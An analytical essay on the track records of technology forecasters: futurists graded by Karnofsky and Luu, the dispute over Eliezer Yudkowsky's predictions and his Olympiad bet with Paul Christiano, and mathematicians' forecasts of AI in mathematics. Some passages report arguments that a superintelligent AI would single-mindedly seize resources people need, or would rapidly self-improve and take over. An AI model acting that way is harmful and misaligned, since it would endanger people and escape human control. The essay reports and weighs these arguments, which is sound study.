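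The database also over-represents bold people. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a re-analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found that people who made public statements gave earlier dates for AI than similar people who answered surveys. The few predictions made before 1980 probably also had earlier dates than those made afterward. But a survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie in the early 1970s suggests that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The founders' famous forecasts are therefore poor evidence of what their whole field believed, though they are better evidence about the people the public heard.

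Studies of professional futurists have had mixed results. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about technology decades ahead. To avoid selecting people famous for being right, he picked the three best-known science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. The consultancy Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions. The table covers the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

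| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out ambiguous ones | Correct, counting ambiguous ones as misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

On the predictions that Arb considered difficult, Asimov was right 48% of the time, Clarke 58% and Heinlein 6%. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly expected transport to move towards vehicles travelling a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. All three had scientific or technical training and became famous for writing well, so neither quality explains why Heinlein did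 so much worse.

The software engineer Dan Luu judged futurists much more harshly in the same year. He graded predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, taking each prediction as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu compared them with a few people he remembered as accurate, including Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon and later Google, who got about half of nine predictions right. Luu admits that choosing people from memory could bias the comparison.

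Luu and Karnofsky disagree most clearly about Kurzweil. An admirer scored a list of 147 Kurzweil predictions as 86% accurate, and Luu scored the same list at 7%. Karnofsky relied on other people's assessments of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. The assessors rated about as many of the forecasts for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false, and they rated 52% of the forecasts for 2019 outright false. Karnofsky calls this record somewhere between mediocre and fine. Luu objects that counting a "weakly true" prediction as a success is too generous, because the prediction is false as written. A reply, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, disputes Luu's grading and defends Karnofsky.

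Both can be right, because they ask different questions. A vague or partly correct forecast may help a reader imagine the future, which interested Karnofsky, and still be too unreliable to plan around. Without probabilities, nobody can calculate Brier scores, and the percentage of predictions that come true depends heavily on how difficult they were. Bryan Caplan, the economist who defended experts against Tetlock, had won all 23 of his resolved bets when Luu wrote. As Luu points out, he did it mostly by betting against other people's rash claims, a method that would never identify a major change long in advance. Kurzweil has taken the risk of predicting such changes, with at least one notable success. He predicted for years that a computer would pass Turing's test by 2029, and one passed Turing's original five-minute version before then.

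One of Kurzweil's forecasts went wrong in the same way as Newcomb's. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. The mathematics is sound, since someone whose life expectancy rises by more than a year every year never runs out of remaining years. But Luu found that life expectancy was rising by only about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which doesn't help people who already live long lives.

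Luu thinks the accurate forecasters he studied all had deep knowledge of the particular subject. His best example is a set of internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, in which Bill Gates and his colleagues foresaw how the web browser would threaten their business. Tetlock's finding that extra knowledge soon stops helping seems to conflict with this, but his experts mostly answered questions about politics and economics, while Gates was asking whether a trend he could observe from inside the industry would continue.

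Deep knowledge was not enough to make Hinton's forecast accurate. Nor was it enough for Steve Ballmer, Gates's successor at Microsoft, who said there was no chance that the iPhone would gain a significant share of the market. Ballmer understood software and had excellent information, but the outcome depended on what customers wanted from a phone. When a mathematician or an AI researcher gives a minister a date for mass unemployment, she could ask what else the date depends on besides the speed of AI research, and whether the adviser knows anything about it. For office jobs, that might include what firms pay to change their systems, who is liable for mistakes, and how much more of the work customers would buy if it became cheaper.

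## The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky's record matters more than most futurists' because many people who work on the dangers of AI have relied on his judgement. He is an American writer without a degree who has argued since the early 2000s that an AI far more intelligent than people could wipe out humanity. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and popularise that idea. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and started LessWrong, a website about reasoning where his essays won him a large following.

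In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that humanity would almost certainly fail to control such an AI and could at best "die with dignity". He meant that people should keep working to improve the odds, however poor, but the essay frightened many readers. In a May post, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the pseudonymous writer Jotto999 (2022) complained that Yudkowsky implied he was a great forecaster without making forecasts that anyone could score. In a June post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) reviewed some of Yudkowsky's old predictions. He concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk any more than to any other smart person who has thought about AI for a long time.

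Garfinkel thought the reaction to the April essay showed how much people deferred to Yudkowsky, because the essay contained hardly any new arguments. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, replied that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the months before. Both may be partly right. One reader admitted to studying Yudkowsky's next long post mostly because of his record and writing ability, and said that the same post by a stranger would probably have gone unread. Eloquence can therefore draw people to an argument even if they then judge it on its merits. Garfinkel acknowledges that Yudkowsky has often warned people against deferring to him.

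### Nanotechnology and a small, brilliant team

Garfinkel gave six examples, which he called cherry-picked. He wrote that a full review of Yudkowsky's predictions would surely be more favorable, that he had not fully read some of the works he discussed, and that there was about a 50% chance he would later want to correct something. He thought a biased sample was fair because Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes.

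The oldest example is an essay that Yudkowsky finished in 1999, when he was about 20. He expected nanotechnology (machines that can build things atom by atom) to arrive "no later than 2010". He thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain and could destroy the planet, so humanity needed to build a superintelligent AI first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute, which originally set out to build such an AI itself.

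Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, compared this to digging up someone's high-school essays, especially since Yudkowsky's own website disowns what he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel replied that very few teenagers decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. He also found the old prediction strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one about AI. Bensinger agreed that Yudkowsky got the date wrong, but noted that Eric Drexler, the leading authority on nanotechnology, had been guessing 2013 or 2015. He added that Yudkowsky has not always expected technology to arrive early. For example, Yudkowsky expected computers to take longer to master the board game Go than the researcher Carl Shulman expected.

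One reader wondered whether it was fair to count humanity's survival against Yudkowsky, since nobody would have been around to credit him if he had been right. Another replied that if a prisoner is sure a device in his cell is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding every minute, his cellmate has excellent reason to doubt it after twelve hours without an explosion. The first reader conceded the point. The forecast also failed regardless of what the technology's effects would have been, because the technology had not arrived by 2010.

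In the second example, from 2001, Yudkowsky expected his institute's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Habryka pointed out that Yudkowsky described this in the same passage as only a guess. The institute was also planning a programming language called Flare, and promised in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who defends Yudkowsky on most of the other examples, remembers finding the idea of Flare ludicrous at the time and says that hardly any work went into it.

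By 2005 Yudkowsky had a new theory of AI, which he thought might let the institute manage with fewer programmers. "But those few people will have to be brilliant," he wrote. He said he knew people who had understood his earlier AI paper on the first try and could fill in gaps from a few hints, but who still lacked the ability to work on an AI project.

This prediction is especially relevant to whether to trust brilliant people, because Yudkowsky assumed that brilliance was the main thing missing. He described how a deeper theory and cleverer people could make up for a small team and a short schedule. AI has instead advanced mainly through large companies training neural networks with vast amounts of data and computing power. Many of the people involved are exceptionally able, but they have still needed those resources.

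Gwern objected that the success of neural networks does not prove Yudkowsky's early papers wrong. Gwern said Yudkowsky had always accepted that other methods might produce AI, but favoured a more logical approach because he thought it could be made safe. Garfinkel answered that nobody seems to have built anything significant on the papers since. Yudkowsky later wrote that the theory in the earlier paper was no longer useful for building AI. Even Bensinger called it "very dumb" to have expected the institute's first untested idea to succeed.

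### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would transform the world. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that the debate has a kind of iconic status among people who think about humanity's technological future. Yudkowsky imagined what he called "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team with some deep insights would write a program that could improve its own code, and it would do so repeatedly until it was far more capable than the rest of the world. People call this scenario "foom", or a fast take-off. Hanson expected slower progress, shared among many organisations and driven more by computing power and accumulated knowledge than by a few insights.

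When Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said this did not sound right except perhaps at the end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He suggested that it would take some years of work to reach a critical point, after which there would be an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology and further improvement after it. Garfinkel considers even this milder scenario extreme enough to need very strong support.

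Yudkowsky argued partly from biology. A person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind can't be very long. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but contribute nothing to science, so a small change in design can make an enormous difference. Garfinkel accepts that a fairly short program might be able to do whatever a person can, but he objects that learning to do it could still take far more computing power than a clever team in a basement would have. Newcomb made a comparable mistake about flight when he relied on geometry to settle a question that depended on the power of engines.

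Yudkowsky later claimed in an exchange with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, that he had done better than Hanson "compared to the way that history went". Jotto999 quotes this as an example of a claim that nobody can score, but parts of it have good support. Hanson had predicted that AI systems would be able to use Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people have entered by hand since the 1980s, well before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models learn from ordinary writing, so Hanson was wrong, as Zack Davis pointed out in the discussion under Jotto999's post. Hanson also thought that the first human-level AI would probably be a copy of a human brain running on a computer, but neural networks have progressed much faster than brain copying.

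Like Hanson, Christiano expects AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky does, but he harshly criticized one of Hanson's methods. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in the past 20 years, and used their answers to estimate that human-level AI was about 300 years away. One researcher said that work on analogies had come 5% of the way. In 2022, Christiano gave an OpenAI language model ten random puzzles of the kind she had studied, and it got nine right.

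Christiano rated Yudkowsky's side of the debate above Hanson's overall, but did not think Yudkowsky had clearly won. He thought Yudkowsky was right to be optimistic about AI's progress and to expect general methods to beat specialised ones. But he thought events had counted against Yudkowsky's view that a handful of people could suddenly take over the world with AI, because AI projects already cost billions of dollars and the best results increasingly came from the biggest ones.

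Habryka disagreed about small teams, arguing in 2022 that about ten good people could still do work at the frontier of AI. Ten months later OpenAI published a list of contributors to GPT-4, and Davis counted about 290 names. Habryka agreed that this was evidence against his view, though he still expected some small groups to stay within a year of the leaders.

Either man can still appear to have won the debate, depending on which questions a reader considers central. Gwern thinks the history of neural networks confirms Yudkowsky's view, because short, simple programs turned out to solve problems in many fields. Garfinkel thinks it confirms Hanson's emphasis on data and computing power, although Hanson did not foresee this kind of AI either. The most important disagreement was about how abruptly AI will improve once it can do most of the work of improving itself, and past progress does not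 settle that. Hanson has not moved much closer to Yudkowsky's view. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debate AI x risk*, Shapira reports that Hanson still puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, while Shapira himself puts it at about 50%.

### Confidence in unfinished arguments

Garfinkel's other examples concern how sure Yudkowsky was, rather than predictions with a known outcome. Yudkowsky recalls that in the early 2010s he thought there was roughly a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe. Garfinkel believes the arguments available then had too many gaps to justify a figure that high. In particular, they usually began by arguing that a fast take-off was likely, and many researchers have since become less convinced of that.

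Habryka, who puts the chance of catastrophe above 50%, thinks Yudkowsky was not confident enough. He thinks it matters little to the argument whether AI passes human intelligence in a week or in four years, because either would leave people too little time. Garfinkel puts the chance of catastrophe this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he calls extremely high in its way. Nobody can check these estimates yet. Garfinkel's example is persuasive mainly to people who already agree with him about the arguments.

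The fifth example involves a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that someone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if she were maximising the expected value of some numerical goal. Someone whose choices are inconsistent can lose money for nothing. For example, if she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, she might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink she started with. Yudkowsky began an introductory talk on AI risk in 2016 with an argument of this kind. Many listeners took him to mean that a very intelligent AI will be consistent, so it will pursue a goal single-mindedly and therefore seize resources that people need.

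Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had objected that this does not follow. Almost any behaviour, even that of an AI that does nothing, maximises some goal if we can choose the goal afterwards. But in a comment on Garfinkel's post, Shah suggested a more charitable reading of the talk: companies build AI systems to get things done, and a system that does this well will probably have something like beliefs and goals, which could be bad. Garfinkel said that in a second version he would add caveats to this example or leave it out.

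Garfinkel's last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken account of these misses. Bensinger listed several essays in which Yudkowsky describes his early mistakes at length, including "The Magnitude of His Own Folly". Garfinkel replied that these mostly explain why Yudkowsky was slow to see that AI could be dangerous. He had looked for a passage on what the failed nanotechnology forecast had taught Yudkowsky about predicting disasters, but found none. Habryka found a passage in which Yudkowsky mocks his own forecasts from 1999, and read it as Yudkowsky admitting that he had known nothing then about biases or probability distributions. Habryka conceded that the passage was rather obscure.

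### Original thinkers and reliable probabilities

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought Garfinkel was judging Yudkowsky by the wrong standard. He called a mixed record "the price of entry" for breaking new ground, which he considered very different from forecasting the weather or next year's events. He argued that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made a big claim. In his view, choosing whom to trust by counting mistakes would reward people who say little or repeat the average opinion.

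Gwern responded similarly to Garfinkel's evidence that researchers had become less worried about a fast take-off, pointing out that almost nobody took the danger seriously when Yudkowsky began. Gwern thinks most of the organisations whose staff answered the survey would not exist without him, and that even if their staff now hold somewhat milder views than his, they have moved a very long way in his direction. Another commenter compared Yudkowsky to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb years before others did but was wrong about several other things, including who would win the war.

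Garfinkel accepted most of this but distinguished whether Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. He gave the example of an imaginary forecaster who says in 2020 that there is a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invades Ukraine, everyone else raises their estimate but stays much closer to 0% than to 50%. The forecaster had noticed a danger that others had neglected, but her estimate may still have been much too high. Theirs may have been better all along, even though they moved towards hers.

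Garfinkel saw reasons to give a pioneer's views extra weight, mainly that she has had longer to think. But she may be attached to her theory, and she may have been early only because she needed less evidence than others to be convinced. People who started as sceptics and were later persuaded have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel gave the example of Holden Karnofsky, who publicly dismissed AI risk and later analysed why he had been wrong.

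Commenters also disagree about how original Yudkowsky's ideas were. Gwern described Bostrom's influential 2014 book *Superintelligence* as largely an academic presentation of Yudkowsky's ideas. Another commenter cited a mailing list exchange from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligent AI should choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent and have no wish to act morally, which later became a central claim in the case for AI risk.

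The same distinction applies to Yudkowsky's writing on quantum mechanics, where he argues forcefully for the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens. A physicist in the discussion found that Yudkowsky kept reaching the same conclusions as professionals, even where the published literature was muddled. Christiano also thinks many-worlds is probably right, but says Yudkowsky should not have compared it to the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, which would remain true even if physicists were badly wrong about quantum theory. A reader could learn a great deal from Yudkowsky's explanation and still be less confident in many-worlds than he is.

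Shah and Ngo argued about whether the exact probabilities matter. Ngo thought the main benefit of listening to someone like Yudkowsky is learning which ideas to take seriously, so it makes little difference if he is twice as confident as he should be. Shah replied with the example of a charity that wants to prevent human extinction and is deciding whether to fund work against engineered pandemics. That work can save humanity only if AI doesn't destroy it anyway. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50%, the work keeps half its value. If the chance is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, it keeps one ten-thousandth. Other participants doubted that Yudkowsky's real estimate was so high, and one guessed about 95%. At 95%, the work would keep a twentieth of its value, which is still only a tenth of what it would keep at 50%.

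Ngo answered that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's probabilities one at a time. He would first correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give Yudkowsky's whole view of AI a share of the influence. Suppose the value of a research project depends on claims that Yudkowsky considers 90% likely and Ngo 10% likely. If a funder halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, gives it 30% of the weight and gives the rest to Ngo's, the result is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%, only about double Ngo's own estimate. Shah agreed that the method was reasonable but pointed out that the weights still matter, because cutting someone's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget to other people's priorities.

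Ngo's approach suits a research community, which can spread its money and people over several theories and see which turns out well. It suits a minister less well, because she cannot ban a technology in proportion to each adviser's credibility, and the right policy may be quite different if the risk is 5% than if it is 95%. She has good reason to read original thinkers, who may alert her to a danger that nobody else has mentioned, but to decide how large the danger is she also needs people whose probability estimates have proved reliable. Garfinkel later admitted that he had not done enough to show how much weight Yudkowsky should get overall, and that he should have either defended the claim properly or presented the post only as some evidence on the question.

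### Whether unscored claims make a track record

Jotto999's post set stricter conditions for what counts as a forecasting record. The forecasts must be recorded in advance, include probabilities, and be clear enough for people to agree afterwards on whether the event happened. There must also be enough of them to rule out luck or selective memory. Yudkowsky's claims about his debate with Hanson met none of these conditions. Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who keeps predicting trouble and takes credit whenever the market falls.

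The complaint was partly about Yudkowsky's manners. He had mocked the users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit probabilities and have them scored, for moving their forecasts in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had foreseen years earlier. He did not submit forecasts there himself. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a great record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo agreed that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus more than Yudkowsky or himself.

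In a reply in the comments, Yudkowsky claimed to have made a successful advance prediction. In April 2022, the Metaculus date for a certain level of AI had moved about five years closer, and he had asked sarcastically what the forecast would look like in three more years. A month later, the date moved closer by a similar amount. Eli Tyre answered that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten about it.

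A commenter, artifex, added that most Metaculus users would also have expected the forecast to move by five years at some point in the next three years, because it jumped around so much. Its later movement supports this. The Metaculus date for general AI was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 when artifex wrote again. Anyone who had vaguely predicted a large move in either direction could have claimed success.

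The jump that Yudkowsky had mocked also had a reasonable explanation. David Johnston, one of the Metaculus forecasters, said the question required a single system that could both handle language and play a game. His forecast of 2034 partly reflected his doubt that anyone would bother to combine those abilities, even if it was possible. He moved the date to 2026 after DeepMind announced Gato, a single model that did many different tasks.

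Yudkowsky had said he avoided naming dates because he feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions, and that talking about dates was bad for people's mental health. Jotto999 replied that forecasters get better at stating probabilities with practice, and found the concern for mental health odd in someone who tells people they are doomed. Another commenter offered a fairer excuse, which is that keeping forecasts up to date on Metaculus takes a lot of time and pays nothing.

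Yudkowsky has sometimes bet money on his forecasts. A public register of bets showed that he had lost two and won none. In one of them he stood to win 20 times his stake, and a bet at those odds can be sensible even if it will probably lose. A commenter recalled that he bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the stock market reached its lowest point of the year. He also has a bet with Bryan Caplan about whether AI will end the world by 2030. Caplan paid him in advance, because Yudkowsky could not collect after the world ended, and Yudkowsky will owe Caplan about twice as much if the world survives. A handful of bets cannot show whether someone is well calibrated, but bets are harder to reinterpret afterwards than essays.

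A strict standard that excludes claims made without probabilities would rule out evidence of Yudkowsky's failures, including Garfinkel's examples, as well as evidence of his successes. Bensinger thinks it would be a mistake to exclude all such evidence, because nobody can test the main claims about advanced AI with simple experiments today. He would also judge people by the quality of their reasoning and by how well their theories explain what has already happened. But people who disagree about AI also disagree about whose reasoning is good, as the arguments over the 2008 debate showed.

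A sensible compromise is to count unscored claims on both sides and give the most weight to those with a date and a clear outcome. By that measure, Yudkowsky's forecasts that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and that a small institute would build a superhuman AI by about the same time are misses, though his youth partly excuses them. His main success was seeing early that AI would become powerful and that people should worry about controlling it. But he gave no date or probability, so this is better evidence of his originality than of his calibration. Simon and the other founders of AI were similarly right about the direction of progress but wrong about its timing.

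### The Olympiad bet

The clearest test came from Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano in November 2021 about whether AI would transform the world suddenly or gradually. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything that would separate their views, but such a bet was surprisingly hard to find. Yudkowsky suggested several events that he thought more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years before the end of the world, or a company spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on the economy, but it was difficult to find terms under which Yudkowsky could win before the world was about to end. Christiano did not expect anyone to spend $10 trillion training one model until after people had had to face the danger.

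Christiano and Yudkowsky had difficulty even agreeing on what counted as evidence. In the transcript of their conversation, they discuss several new results as they appear. In October 2021 Yudkowsky noted a finding that he considered very slight evidence for Christiano's view. Two weeks later he thought that EfficientZero, a program said to learn Atari games unusually fast, might contradict that view outright. Yudkowsky deserves credit for noting evidence against his own position, but neither man had said in advance what he expected.

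They finally found a question to bet on in the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems over two days. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms, which staked credibility but no money. The main question was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal under the usual time limits. Christiano gave this 8%. Yudkowsky had given at least a 16% chance that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025, whether or not the developers published their system in advance. Christiano later treated this figure as exactly 16%.

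Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. To avoid arguments afterwards, he defined this as problem 6, but would use problem 3 if either problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this.

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the main question had resolved yes. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems each solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which was that year's hardest by Christiano's definition. His doubts about the hardest problem therefore held up better than his doubts about a gold medal. A former Olympiad silver medallist had warned him in 2022 that a machine could win gold in a year with convenient problems and still be far from solving the hardest one.

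Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2. An observer should therefore multiply her earlier odds by 2. If she began with even odds on which of them understood AI better, they become 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky, and her confidence in him rises from 50% to 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.84 / 0.92, or about 0.91, and her confidence would have fallen only to 48%.

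| Confidence in Yudkowsky's view before the bet | After a gold medal | If there had been no gold medal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 80% | 89% | 79% |

Someone who strongly preferred Christiano's judgement beforehand should still prefer it afterwards. Five independent results of this size, all in Yudkowsky's favour, would move even odds to 32 to 1.

Even the table probably overstates what the bet shows, because it is accurate only if the two probabilities came directly from the men's theories of AI. Christiano described his probability as an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and neither man had spent long on the question. One reader suggested multiplying the odds by about 1.05 instead of 2, which would raise an observer's confidence from 50% to 51%. Christiano largely agreed, and wrote that it would be reasonable not to change one's view much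 either way. He expected a gold medal to affect his views about AI much more than his opinion of Yudkowsky. He said it might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a fast take-off from 30% to 50%.

Both men also thought a gold medal unlikely, and it happened. Yudkowsky had given it 16%, for a Brier score of 2 × 0.84² = 1.41, and Christiano 8%, for a score of 2 × 0.92² = 1.69. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.5. When Christiano published the terms, one commenter gave 30%, and another had just placed bets that moved a public prediction market on the same question from 58% down to 40%. A forecast of 40% would have scored 0.72. A third commenter thought that most people working on neural networks would give more than 16%. So Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, but an observer would probably have done better by asking a wider group than by listening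 to either man.

The bet is even weaker evidence about the claim for which Yudkowsky is best known. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. That forecast is conditional and has no date. If governments prevent anyone from building such an AI, nobody will ever be able to score it. Christiano and Yudkowsky had also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk his credibility on a surprising prediction of his own. They found no clear disagreement of that kind that would be settled before the world had changed beyond recognition.

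## Mathematicians' predictions about AI in mathematics

Newcomb was an astronomer writing about engines, and Hinton knew far more about neural networks than about hospitals. Mathematicians forecasting AI in mathematics have a better chance of being right because they know the work that AI is supposed to take over, can tell a deep theorem from a routine one, and have had years of good feedback on proofs. In this field, mathematical brilliance and knowledge of the subject are nearly the same thing, so if brilliance helps people forecast AI at all, it ought to help here.

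The forecasters also include Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose talent is beyond dispute. He began learning calculus at 7 and is the youngest person to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hartnett recounts in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that Tao met Julian Stanley, the founder of the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, in 1985, and that Stanley said he had never seen greater mathematical ability. Tao won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006. He has been making public predictions about computers in mathematics since at least 2014.

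### What AI did in 2025 and 2026

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which settled the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Olympiad problems are hard, but somebody already knows the answers, and contestants have about an hour and a half for each. Research problems can take people years, and by the end of 2025 AI had solved only fairly minor ones.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about the limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture had gone unsolved for 80 years, according to The Washington Post. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, and people had solved only one of the others. *An Anthropic mathematician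 just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below any given number. Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is about 17 million lines long, probably more Lean than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

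*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes a real collaboration. Alpöge had the idea to combine two techniques from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. After that, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This makes several forecasts hard to score, because they were about what AI would do without human help.

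### Four mathematicians' views in late 2024

Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, interviewed three Fields medallists (Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds) and the Olympiad expert Evan Chen. Its article is undated but probably from late 2024, because it refers to OpenAI's o1 model and a newly released set of test problems. All four agreed that machines could in principle do mathematical research without people.

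Borcherds was the most willing to name a date. He thought AI would not overtake human researchers within a year but almost certainly would within a hundred, and he settled on "about ten years or so", or around 2034. He distrusted colleagues who said that AI would never do certain things because it lacked understanding. Some very strong chess players had told him the same about chess computers 20 or 30 years earlier, and the limit they expected never appeared.

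Tao did not expect AI to do research unassisted within three to four years (before about 2028). He thought mathematicians would first need a lot of experience working alongside it. He accepted that full automation might be possible within a decade if someone invested on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Gowers and Chen gave no dates for their predictions in the article. Gowers expected AI eventually to do everything a human mathematician does. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that came close to a gold medal at the 2024 Olympiad, had already surprised him. He called it "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Chen expected language models to be very good at proposing new conjectures, because they are trained on text from so many fields.

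None of these dates has arrived, but they look late. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on November 2026 as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. If so, Borcherds's date was about eight years too late. But Borcherds may still be right if "overtake" means doing better than people in every branch of mathematics, which AI had not done by the end of 2026.

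Whether Tao's forecast was accurate depends just as much on its wording. If OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture counts as unassisted research, the forecast failed in about half the time Tao had allowed, but it could still hold if research includes deciding which questions are worth asking. Tao correctly predicted a period of close collaboration, and Alpöge's work with Claude is a good example. The remark about a Manhattan Project was a conditional forecast, and AI companies have since invested so heavily that they have arguably met its condition.

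Tao and Borcherds had a smaller disagreement that is easier to judge. Tao thought that in about five years a mathematician might be able to explain a proof to an AI system, which would translate it into a form a computer could check. Borcherds said AI was already "pretty close" to doing this for much of human mathematics. Two years later Alpöge and Claude did it for the Riemann hypothesis, so Borcherds was more accurate.

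### Tao's other forecasts

Tao has done better at predicting how mathematicians would work. On a panel of prize-winners in November 2014, he suggested that hundreds of people might one day collaborate on a single project and that computers might check the results. According to Hartnett, the other panellists found this harder to believe than another idea they had discussed, that we live in a simulation.

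Both parts came true within about ten years. In 2023 Tao and a group of volunteers translated one of his new proofs into Lean in three weeks. In 2024 he led a larger group that set out to settle 22 million questions about which algebraic laws imply which others, and computers helped them answer more than 99% within days. Tao was partly predicting his own behaviour, since he organised both projects, but he foresaw something other leading mathematicians thought absurd.

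In a 2023 essay, Tao predicted that by 2026 AI would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research if used properly. Alpöge's account of working with Claude fits that prediction well. Unlike the 2014 forecast, this one had a date, though "trustworthy" and "properly" are somewhat open to interpretation.

Tao has been less successful at predicting speed, even in his own projects. In 2023 he thought he could translate a ten-page paper into Lean in a week, but it took nearly a month. The following year, he wrote that the project on algebraic laws was moving "far, far quicker" than he had expected. Hartnett reports that in 2024 Tao did not think AI would replace mathematicians any time soon.

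Tao's predictions about the Riemann hypothesis show the same contrast. In March 2026 he told an interviewer that mathematicians prize the problem partly because a proof would need either new mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The proof, as Alpöge describes it, draws together much of number theory, which suggests that Tao was right. But Williams reports that shortly before the proof was announced, Tao speculated, without giving a probability, that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, 24 years later than it did.

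### Daniel Litt's bet

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has left a much better record to judge. On 9 March 2025 he began a thread on X that made fun of exaggerated claims about AI. In the discussion that followed, Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed a bet on whether AI could write papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals.

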